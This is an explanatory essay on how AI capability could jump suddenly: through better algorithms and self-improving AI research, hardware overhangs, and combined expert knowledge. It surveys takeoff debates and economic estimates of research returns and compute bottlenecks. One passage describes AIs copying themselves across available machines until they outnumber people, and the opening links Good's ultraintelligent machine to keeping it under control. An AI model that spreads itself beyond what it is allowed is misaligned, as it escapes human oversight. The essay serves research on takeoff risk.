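# Scenarios for a sudden jump in machine intelligence: better algorithms, hardware near the physical limits, and combined expert knowledge

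## What is a sudden jump in machine intelligence, and what could cause one?

A sudden jump in machine intelligence is a gain in the ability of AI systems that happens much faster than expected from the earlier trend. The idea matters most for the takeoff, the period in which AI would go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Writers on the subject describe three possible causes. Researchers could find much better algorithms, the procedures by which a system learns and reasons. Computing hardware could get much closer to its physical limits. A single system could also acquire and combine the knowledge of all human experts.

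Much of this thinking goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his reasoning does not depend on the date, and the philosopher David Chalmers still used that reasoning as the basic argument in *The Singularity*.

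Good's argument implies that machines could keep designing better machines, but not that they would improve quickly. If each machine designed a successor 1 percent better than itself, and the work took two years, their ability would take about 140 years to double. An explosion requires the further assumption that the improvements are large, come quickly, or make later ones easier.

Good also wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People often leave out that condition when they quote him. His concern was what is now called oversight, people's ability to know what an AI system is doing, judge whether it is right, and stop or correct it.

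### Takeoffs, steps and steep climbs

AI Impacts, a research group, describes takeoff as AI going from a small source of influence on the world to an overwhelming one, and admits that the criteria for when this has happened are vague. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He cared about length because it affects how people could respond. Over decades, they could try one policy after another and train new experts. Over months, existing institutions could act, but nobody would have time to build new ones. Over hours, people would have to rely on what they had prepared beforehand. Since even a few months would leave so little time to respond, it makes sense to use a looser definition than Bostrom's and call a takeoff fast if it lasts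 months or less.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, prefers an economic test. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff would be fast by current standards, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent now.

How long a takeoff lasts doesn't determine whether it includes a discontinuity. If a score for ability has doubled every year and now stands at 400, the trend predicts 800 in a year. If the next system comes out a year from now and scores 6,400, that is a discontinuity, because a single step has brought four years' worth of doublings and no system ever scored 1,600 or 3,200. But the score could also reach 6,400 within a year through continuous acceleration. If the next doubling takes six months and each later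 one takes half as long as the one before, the score passes 800 at 6 months, 1,600 at 9, 3,200 at 10.5, and 6,400 at 11.25.

Both are sudden jumps, and yearly tests would give the same two results for each. Monthly tests would give some warning of the acceleration, though two of its four doublings would still fall within ten weeks. The essay *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year.

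### Effort and resistance

Bostrom tried to turn Good's loop into something one could analyze, and wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so a lot of work on a system with high recalcitrance improves it only a little. Katja Grace led an online reading group on the book, and her notes on the chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, describe the equation as true by definition. Using it to make predictions requires assumptions about how the two quantities behave.

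Bostrom expected the effort put into improving a system to rise as it neared human level, first because it would attract money and researchers, and later because it would do more and more of the design work itself. He called the point at which the system contributes most of the effort the crossover. Grace doubted that a project would reach this point easily. For example, if Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster, and its staff spend 0.5 percent of their working time on searches, Google saves 0.05 percent of its work. Its next improvement then arrives 1.0005 times as fast, which is a very weak feedback loop. The strength of the loop for AI that writes AI software has to be measured, and the loop can also be described mathematically.

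Each of the three routes is a way that Bostrom thought resistance, the other half of the fraction, might be low just as a system reached human level.

A project might have everything ready except one key algorithmic insight. Once somebody found it, the system could go directly from below human level to well above it. Grace answered that this seldom happens on a large scale in any technology, and that one could tell the same story about any project.

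Bostrom used "content" to mean what a system knows, as opposed to how cleverly it reasons. He imagined a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of a computer. Within a few weeks it would master the Library of Congress and know more than any human, without any improvement to its algorithms. The unread library is a content overhang, a stock of knowledge that a new system could exploit at once.

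There could also be a hardware overhang. If the right software comes late, cheap chips may already be plentiful. Luke Muehlhauser and Bostrom, in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), describe AIs that copy themselves across existing machines until they outnumber people. The size of this effect depends on the hardware the first system needs. Bostrom estimates that a million dollars would scale up a program that runs on a personal computer by a factor of thousands, whereas a program that already needs a supercomputer would be far more expensive to scale.

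Grace's main objection applies to both overhangs. Developers use cheap hardware and free text as soon as these help, which is long before human level, so a human-level system that reads at great speed would already have read the internet. Events have largely supported her. Companies trained today's language models on a large share of the public internet, in some of the largest computing installations in existence, while the models were still far below expert level. One reader in Grace's group suggested that a weaker system might be unable to use the material at all, which would leave it unused until the ability arrived. But the same reader conceded that something else would then have to explain why the ability arrives suddenly. A narrower version is more plausible, in which a system has read everything but still has not put together what specialists in different fields know.

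*Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, sets out Bostrom's second classification, which describes what the end product might be like. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on tasks that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, somewhat as people can do things that other animals cannot.

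The routes match these forms loosely. Better algorithms are the most likely source of higher quality, though an algorithm that needs less computation also increases speed. Faster hardware increases speed, and more hardware allows more copies to run, which together form a collective. A system with the knowledge of all experts resembles a collective of specialists, but it would not need to spend time on meetings. Running one mind ten times faster is generally more useful than running ten minds side by side. The reading-group notes give the example of finding a fact on the internet, where a person at ten times normal speed finishes in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel finish only a little sooner than one. Bostrom thought that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two, so the distinction matters most early on.

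### The dispute over a fast, local takeoff

Writers have disagreed for years about whether a takeoff would be quick and whether it would happen inside a single project. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in a series of blog posts, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought that one system could improve itself until it far surpassed the rest of the world. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could show the public a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and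 dispersed without having displaced any competitors. Hanson concluded that effective tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few key ones. Yudkowsky replied that too little of what Engelbart's team produced went back into improving the team itself.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) gave a different argument for gradual progress. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already transform the economy. In an exchange published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse AI would come first but not that it would transform the economy. He wrote that the Wright brothers did build prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aircraft that flew 80 percent slower. He argued that a design with 95 percent of the right ideas may have almost none of the effect, and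 he thought human evolution showed the same thing. Christiano replied that natural selection had never aimed at general usefulness, whereas developers do, and that a quantity people work hard to raise tends to rise steadily.

Both can be right about different quantities. A score that every laboratory tracks can climb smoothly while some ability that depends on a threshold, such as working for a week without a fatal mistake, appears within a few months. The dispute is then about which abilities have thresholds and how much depends on those abilities, and examples from aviation cannot settle that.

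### How far, and how fast

The routes can be compared in FLOP, the unit researchers use to count the computation that goes into an AI system. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single sum or product of two numbers. The totals are so large that researchers describe them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Forethought is a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its paper *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) supposes that developers might use 10^29 FLOP to train the first AI at the level of the best humans, and that a human learns with about 10^24. The gap is five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000.

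An algorithm that gets the same result with a hundredth of the computation is as good as a hundred times the hardware. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical computation by the efficiency of the software. A laboratory with ten times the chips and software a hundred times as efficient has a thousand times the effective compute. Forethought puts the recent growth of effective compute in training at one doubling about every three months, or sixteenfold a year. The measure suits algorithms and hardware better than it suits combined knowledge, since a system might learn to connect two sciences without any change in its effective compute.

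Forethought distinguishes how far a route could go from how long it would take. It very roughly estimates that software could improve by about twelve orders of magnitude before reaching effective physical limits, and chip technology by about six. Each route also has a built-in delay. Training a new leading model takes around three months. Getting a new chip technology into factories and printing a stock of chips takes many months, or years if the gain depends on new factories. How far a route could go does somewhat affect its speed, because accelerating progress can keep accelerating for longer when the limits are far off.

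Each route raises two questions, how far it could go before it ran out and how suddenly it could get there. A route can be sudden without going far, or go far without being sudden. A machine might absorb an unread library in a few weeks and then have nothing left to read, while chips might improve a millionfold but take decades to do it.

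## Could AI that improves its own software produce a jump on existing chips?

A developer that finds a better algorithm can use it at once on the chips it already owns, so software has the shortest built-in delay of the three routes. If AI progress underwent self-sustaining acceleration while the stock of chips stayed fixed, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. "Software" here means everything about an AI system except the hardware, including its architecture, training data, training method, and the surrounding programs that let it use tools or work through long tasks.

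In this loop, AI systems do AI research, and some of that research reduces the computation AI needs to do the same work. The same chips can then run more AI researchers, or better ones, which carry out the next round of research.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimated how large this workforce could be once AI can match expert researchers. OpenAI has enough chips to generate roughly 10^13 tokens (word fragments) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a person's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, though the paper notes that this could be off by a factor of ten either way. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost about as much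 to run as today's systems, and it does not address whether 20 million researchers could find enough different things to try.

Such a workforce would raise the pace of progress once when it arrived, and could keep raising it as the workforce itself improved. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson distinguish these effects in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They expect the one-time increase soon after AI can do all AI research, and they use a simple economic model to test whether further acceleration would follow. Only further acceleration would make it an explosion, but the one-time increase might already be a sudden jump.

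### How the returns to research set the pace

The main obstacle to the loop is that ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Researchers can't make these discoveries again, and the next one will probably take more work.

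Whether the loop speeds up or dies down depends on the returns to research effort, which economists write as r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If doubling all the research effort so far makes software four times as efficient, r is 2, because efficiency has doubled twice.

Suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Doubling efficiency once requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the workforce is now twice as large, since the same chips run twice as many researchers. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives the change in time:

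Length of a doubling / length of the one before = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(-(r-1)/r)

At r = 1 the work and the workforce grow at the same rate, so every doubling takes equally long. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more if it is below 1. The table shows the effect over ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, when the first takes six months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the one before | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
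|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 79% as long | about 3 weeks | 2.2 years |
| 1 | equally long | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 135% as long | about 7 years | 27 years |

All the times in the table scale with the length of the first doubling. Six months is about how long a doubling has taken human researchers, so the table leaves out the one-time speedup from adding millions of AI researchers. If that speedup were tenfold, the first four doublings would take about four months even at r = 0.7, compared with two years at the human pace. Progress would slow down after that, so returns below 1 rule out an explosion but not a sudden jump.

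### Estimates of r

Nobody has yet fully automated AI research, so all estimates of r are based on research done by people. Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every year while effort takes two years to double, r is 2.

Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of six months for efficiency after collecting figures from several fields. OpenAI had found that training an image-recognition program in 2019 took one forty-fourth of the computation needed in 2012, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. Its estimates were four to six months for translation and the game of Go, and only 25 days for the video game Dota, but those analyses were rougher and covered shorter periods. For language models, the research group Epoch AI estimated a doubling time of eight months between 2012 and 2023,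 with a confidence interval of five to fourteen months. An informal analysis of the cost of running language models gave 3.6 months, but cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins account for part of that improvement.

Eth and Davidson then compared efficiency gains with growth in the number of researchers and concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing. Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates gives their range for r as 1 to 4. Eth and Davidson also looked at algorithms outside AI and found that, over several decades, close to half of the classes they considered had seen almost no gain in efficiency on large problems. r could therefore fall if AI research came to resemble work on one of those classes.

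In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho of Epoch AI and the economist Parker Whitfill fitted the standard economic model of research to computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They used the number of published papers as a measure of research effort. Their central estimates of r all fell between 1.2 and 1.9, with computer vision at about 1.3 and language models at about 1.9. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take between 1.7 and 3.1 years across that range. But the 90 percent intervals are wide, running from 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, from 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and from 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, the only field whose interval lies entirely above 1.

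Ho and Whitfill acknowledge weaknesses in their data. Counting papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique inspired by work in computer vision. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant. Economists built the model for whole economies, where research effort grows by a few percent a year. With an unlimited number of researchers, it predicts unlimited progress almost immediately, even though experiments take time to finish.

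Chan and colleagues turned these estimates into a timetable. They averaged the results for the three fields and started from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the last, and progress is ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. This is somewhat faster than the formula above would give, because their average implies that doubling research effort more than doubles the rate of progress. Economists usually assume the opposite, since researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If doubling effort exactly doubled the rate of progress, the same r would give a tenfold speed-up after nearly two years. This assumption therefore changes the date by about six months, whereas if r were below 1, the speed-up would never come.

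Chan and colleagues also discuss a more worrying bias. Companies used more and more computation for training during the years the data cover, and some innovations help a lot in large training runs but hardly at all in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues, whose figures Tadepalli uses, retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale produced all but a factor of about 2.6 of that gain.

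If only that factor of 2.6 counted, r would be about 0.1 and the feedback loop would be negligible, but that estimate is probably too low. In a software explosion, developers would keep their existing chips without adding more, so an innovation that helps only in very large training runs would still help at the size they have already reached. They would lose the extra benefit of making the runs larger every year, which is a reason to expect a lower r than the historical data show, though nobody knows how much lower.

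### Whether experiments need more chips

Researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run AI. If the number of chips stays fixed during an intelligence explosion, there could be plenty of researchers but too few chips to test their ideas.

Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate that counts computation as an input. They used figures for OpenAI from late 2022 to 2025, when its spending on computation grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models improved about threefold a year. They gave computation two-thirds of the weight because it took up roughly two-thirds of research spending. This put r at just under 1. But with the chips fixed, only labour can grow. On the simplest assumption about how labour and computation combine, this cuts every estimate of r to about a third. The estimate of 1.9 for language models falls to 0.6, and the loop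 of self-improvement slows down.

That simplest assumption might be wrong in either direction. Good researchers might make up for scarce chips by choosing their experiments more carefully, or every idea might eventually need a large, expensive test, however clever the researcher. Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, more of one input can make up for a lack of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input eventually caps output.

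*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily computation can replace employees, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years. If the companies responded by using far more computation per employee, that suggests computation can replace employees. On this reasoning, the elasticity was 2.58, well above 1, and a software explosion would be possible if r is high enough.

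Models had grown so much that an experiment at nearly full size had become more expensive, even though each unit of computation had become cheaper. Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments of that size instead of raw computation and estimated an elasticity of -0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, so an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible, partly because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

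The two results come from the same 27 yearly observations but differ because of one assumption about how large an experiment has to be, and the data can't show which result is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on computation for research as for training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, so they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong."

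Eth and Davidson offer a way around the bottleneck. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more experiments. This works if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability, which take less and less compute to train. But if they need experiments close to the size of the latest model, a fixed stock of chips can run only a limited number. Researchers already extrapolate from small experiments to large ones with some success, and Chan and colleagues think they could get better at it, but consider the evidence mixed.

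Even a real ceiling may be quite high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson works through an example that assumes an elasticity of about 0.83, slightly on the side where scarce chips limit progress. Unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. That isn't an explosion, but a year of progress would take about 12 days. The essay also quotes Epoch AI as saying that it knows of no good estimate of the elasticity, and a lower value would lower the ceiling.

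### What happens before full automation

The calculation so far assumes that AI does all the research, which isn't yet true at AI companies. Anthropic, for example, reports that in August 2026 AI completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. Tadepalli, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, modeled what a software explosion would require if people always kept some of the tasks.

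Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of progress that a single r combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of computation yields on those tasks. In the usual models, enough weak researchers equal one strong one, so enough first-year students could replace the best researcher in the field. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and he is probably right.

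An explosion requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough, and fast progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other. Suppose AI becomes a thousand times as efficient at writing code, but people still have to decide which projects to pursue. Those decisions will soon take up most of the time, and further gains in coding will hardly matter. Or suppose AI learns to do almost every task but runs no more efficiently. The same chips then have to be divided among more tasks, and the total supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

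To measure efficiency, Tadepalli pooled four estimates. The one he considers most relevant is based on the falling cost of getting a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of better hardware. To measure capability, he used the time horizon developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI completes half the time. It had been doubling every 131 days since 2023. Using the spread of task lengths in METR's test suite, he calculated that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. He attributed a little under half of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to more computation.

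This gave returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both have to exceed 1, and capability appears to be well above that while efficiency is barely above it. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. Capability exceeded 1 in 85 percent of them, efficiency in 56 percent, and both in 49 percent, which is the share that ended in an explosion. He says that 49 percent isn't the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on the input ranges he chose, and he considers the data too noisy to support a precise probability.

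A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. It was also the main source of uncertainty. An explosion occurred in 85 percent of the simulations in the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of those in the slowest fifth. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten or more.

The 1.07 also depends on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli divided the growth of efficiency by the growth of research staff. Including OpenAI's computation as well, with Ho and Whitfill's weights, would have given about 0.8. He acknowledges that his model leaves out the computation needed for experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. But the model also treats an AI that judges which research directions to pursue better than any human as only a more efficient worker. If one brilliant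 researcher can do what no number of average ones can, the model understates what such an AI would contribute.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

At r = 1.5, the formula for doubling times implies that the first ten doublings take about 26 months and that infinitely many more follow in the next three months. Nobody in the field expects this to happen. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation before reaching a limit. The value of r would have to drop below 1 before the gains ran out.

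Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, found a second problem, which applies however much room for improvement there is. The formula treats improvement as continuous, as if every discovery could be used immediately. In practice, somebody has to train a new system and put it to use before it can do any research. Ord calls the time taken by one round of improvement the generation time. Infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take four years. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total has no limit. The size of the gain in each round hardly matters, since even a small fixed gain would add up without limit in a finite time if the generation time shrank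 fast enough.

Growth can be faster than exponential even if the generation time never shortens, provided that the percentage gain per generation keeps rising without levelling off. Many economic models do not distinguish this from growth that reaches infinity on a particular date, because in their equations anything faster than exponential does so. Ord traces this first to the form of the equations, which make the rate of progress proportional to some power of the system's current ability. With no delay, only a narrow range of other equations give faster-than-exponential growth that never reaches infinity. Once he includes the delay, such growth becomes the default.

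In the example with r = 1.5, every doubling from the fifth onwards takes less time than the three months or so needed to train a leading model. If improvements reach the AI researchers only when a new model replaces the old one, once every three months, a thousandfold gain takes about three years instead of 2.2. But the gains per generation grow, so that the twelfth generation is about four times as efficient as the eleventh, and the fourteenth is about 13 times as efficient as the thirteenth. A minimum generation time therefore delays the explosion, but it also makes efficiency rise in large steps, with no intermediate models to test.

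Developers could shorten the generations by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, or by making training more efficient so that models reach a given ability sooner. Ord doubts that generations can keep getting shorter indefinitely. He notes that the shortest loops, such as an AI rewriting the program that manages its own work, take seconds but improve only a small part of the whole system, so they would soon stop producing gains. He finds it quite plausible that growth would accelerate while AI shortens the generation time, continue at a steady but very fast exponential rate once that time reaches its minimum, and level off as the remaining improvements run out.

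He also doubts that efficiency is a good measure of intelligence. Much recent progress has come in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check an answer and the system can learn from thousands of its own attempts. AI research has some of the same advantages, because an AI can change a training method and quickly see whether it helped. Biology mostly lacks them because its experiments are slow and expensive. Even unlimited computing power might not give a system good judgment in fields where nobody can reliably score the answers. An explosion could therefore produce AI that is far better than people at AI research and much less impressive elsewhere, unless the AI also found a new way of learning.

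### How strong the loop is now

People use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for everything from an AI that helps a programmer to a system that designs its successors alone. Tom Cunningham, Whitfill and seven other economists avoided it as a technical term in their paper. They asked whether the feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in human labour or training computation. Such acceleration is necessary for an explosion but not sufficient. According to Chan and colleagues, who draw on this work, the gains in research productivity from AI haven't reached the necessary level, but newer systems are probably getting close.

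The judgment rests on a rough calculation. In METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a short note about the paper, Cunningham and Whitfill call their estimates very loose and a first draft. They are least sure how much a more capable model raises the rate of algorithmic progress. They list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data and of computation for experiments, and the possibility that AI becomes good at research but not at much else. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

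This is compatible with r above 1, because the estimates of r describe what would happen after AI had taken over all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues ask about AI that still works alongside people. A loop could be too weak to sustain itself today but become strong enough later because AI does more of the work. The calculations do not show how quickly the change would come. If the last tasks to be automated are also the ones that slow down the rest of the research, most of the effect might arrive only when AI learns to do them.

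Better data would help, but much of it exists only inside the companies. Ho and Whitfill also want experiments. One would give researchers randomly chosen budgets of computation and compare how many useful innovations they find. Another would test how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. Both would help determine whether scarce chips would stop the loop, but a test at the scale of the newest models needs as much computation as training one of them, and only a few companies can afford that.

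## Could one new kind of algorithm bring a jump by itself?

The estimates of r treat software progress as a steady flow of improvements that AI might speed up. But some writers think one new learning method could be so much better than today's methods that it would cause a jump by itself, even if people did all the research. The best-known argument for this comes from human evolution.

### The step from chimpanzee to human

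Human and chimpanzee brains are very similar biologically, yet only humans have landed on the Moon. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked what this implies about the returns on improving a mind, especially whether each gain is much harder to achieve than the one before.

He saw no sign of that in the fossil record. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*, an earlier relative with a much smaller brain. Throughout, natural selection worked by random mutation, without foresight. He argued that if such a clumsy process kept getting good returns, an AI that could redesign itself should do far better, because each gain would speed up the search for the next.

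Yudkowsky attributes most of the gap in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees to better algorithms in the brain, even though human brains are also about four times as large. He reasons that natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so humans would have appeared much sooner if a larger brain had been enough.

He also thinks that better algorithms made larger brains more worthwhile. The brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same work with 19 percent. If extra thinking were worth little, the brain would shrink and the body would use the energy elsewhere. Instead, the brains of human ancestors grew. By analogy, a better AI algorithm could make existing chips more useful, and its developer could run it on many of them at once.

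Yudkowsky admits that this evidence is only qualitative. It counts against the idea that every gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, since a fourfold increase was enough for humans. But it doesn't show how much a better algorithm would add, and the change took millions of years.

Culture may also explain much of the gap. People can pass on what they learn, so discoveries accumulate over generations, and there are far more people than chimpanzees. If most of the human advantage came from crossing the threshold at which knowledge starts to accumulate, an AI couldn't get the same gain by crossing it again. Yudkowsky raised this objection himself and replied that humans may be only 1 percent of the way past the threshold, since they can't copy a skill directly from one head to another as AIs could. He recognized that the first 1 percent might bring most of the benefit but doubted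 it, partly because the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than writing or speech.

Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that a species as young as ours had already crossed every important threshold. He is probably right, but we can't infer from this what the next threshold is or whether a single algorithm could cross it. Language models also weaken the analogy with chimpanzees. They learn from human writing from the start, so they had much of the benefit of human culture while they were still far below human ability.

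### A learning method like the brain's

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes describes how a single algorithm might cause a jump. Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does, thinks there is a fairly simple, undiscovered "core of intelligence". His main evidence is the cortex, the outer part of the brain, which he regards as one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome. It has changed little since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, yet it allowed people to invent farming, computers and rockets.

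Byrnes believes that language models lack this core and will never reach superintelligence, though he doesn't argue for that in the essay. In his view, nearly all their power comes from imitating human text, which gives them useful abilities quickly but naturally limits them to what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work most things out for itself, so whatever took it to human level would also take it further. He compares it to AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human was difficult, but going far beyond that took little extra work.

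He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system of this kind from scratch, using a thousandth of the computation that went into the language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the new system would need about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

Byrnes also thinks that once the method did anything impressive, another 0 to 30 person-years of research would take it to superintelligence. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the same progress takes millions of person-years. The work would take two years at most, and possibly no time at all if a single training run took the method from apparently irrelevant to superintelligent. He thinks the new method is probably 5 to 25 years away.

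In Bostrom's fraction, this is a case of very low recalcitrance. AI wouldn't have to contribute to the research, so the jump could happen even if r were well below 1.

The human brain shows that a far more efficient way of learning is possible. A jump also requires that a partial version of the method be of little use, and the brain is weaker evidence for that. AlphaZero is a mixed example. In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader estimates that going from a skilled human's level to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much computation. He also points out that Go and chess programs took many years to pass through the human range. But he cites a training run in which AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to above the best in about 25 hours. That run would look like a jump on its own, even though the field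 as a whole progressed gradually.

### Whether a worse version would come first

Byrnes's scenario conflicts with Christiano's argument that a slightly worse AI would come first, because it is easier to build, and would already transform the economy. Christiano expects this earlier AI to bring growth almost as fast, and military capabilities almost as great, as an incredibly intelligent AI would, so the last step would make less difference.

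Christiano replied to the argument from evolution that developers aim at general usefulness, which natural selection never did. According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, he still gives the argument some weight. But developers who constantly look for useful changes would normally exploit one while its effect was still small.

The disagreement then depends on whether developers could overlook a simple but powerful idea, as a commenter points out in the forum discussion *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*. Such changes must have existed, since humans evolved, but we can't infer from this whether AI researchers would miss the equivalent.

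Byrnes concedes that people rarely discover a very profitable technology suddenly when they could have had it years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases and a baseball bat with a new shape that became popular in 2025, but neither had attracted nearly as much research as AI does. His better comparison is with mathematics, where proofs that look elegant in hindsight can take a long time to find. Nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize. A simple algorithm could be just as hard to find, and nobody would make money from it until they understood it.

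Even so, it might become useful before it was complete. The reader who discussed AlphaZero expects developers to combine an early version with language models, or to train it by imitation as well, so that it improves on existing systems sooner. They could also make up for its inefficiency with more computation. He thinks someone would use a large cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Byrnes replies that a gradual takeoff needs some obstacle that is slow to remove, and he can't see what it would be. The reader answers that making the algorithm a thousand times more efficient would take a while.

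The cost of training probably isn't the obstacle. Another reader of *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that 3 × 10^23 FLOP, perhaps as much computation as a brain does in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025. At that price, Byrnes's training run would cost about $13,000. University laboratories can afford that, so the obstacle must be finding the idea, and nobody knows how hard that is. Researchers have tried several alternatives to the transformer, but so far these have only roughly matched it.

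### The transformer and gains that grow with scale

The transformer is the clearest recent example of one new algorithm making a large difference. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared it with the LSTM, an earlier design that reads text one word after another. They trained small models of both kinds, with no more than 29 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and measured how much computation each needed to predict text equally well. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much as the transformer to reach a modest standard, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a factor of about 77.

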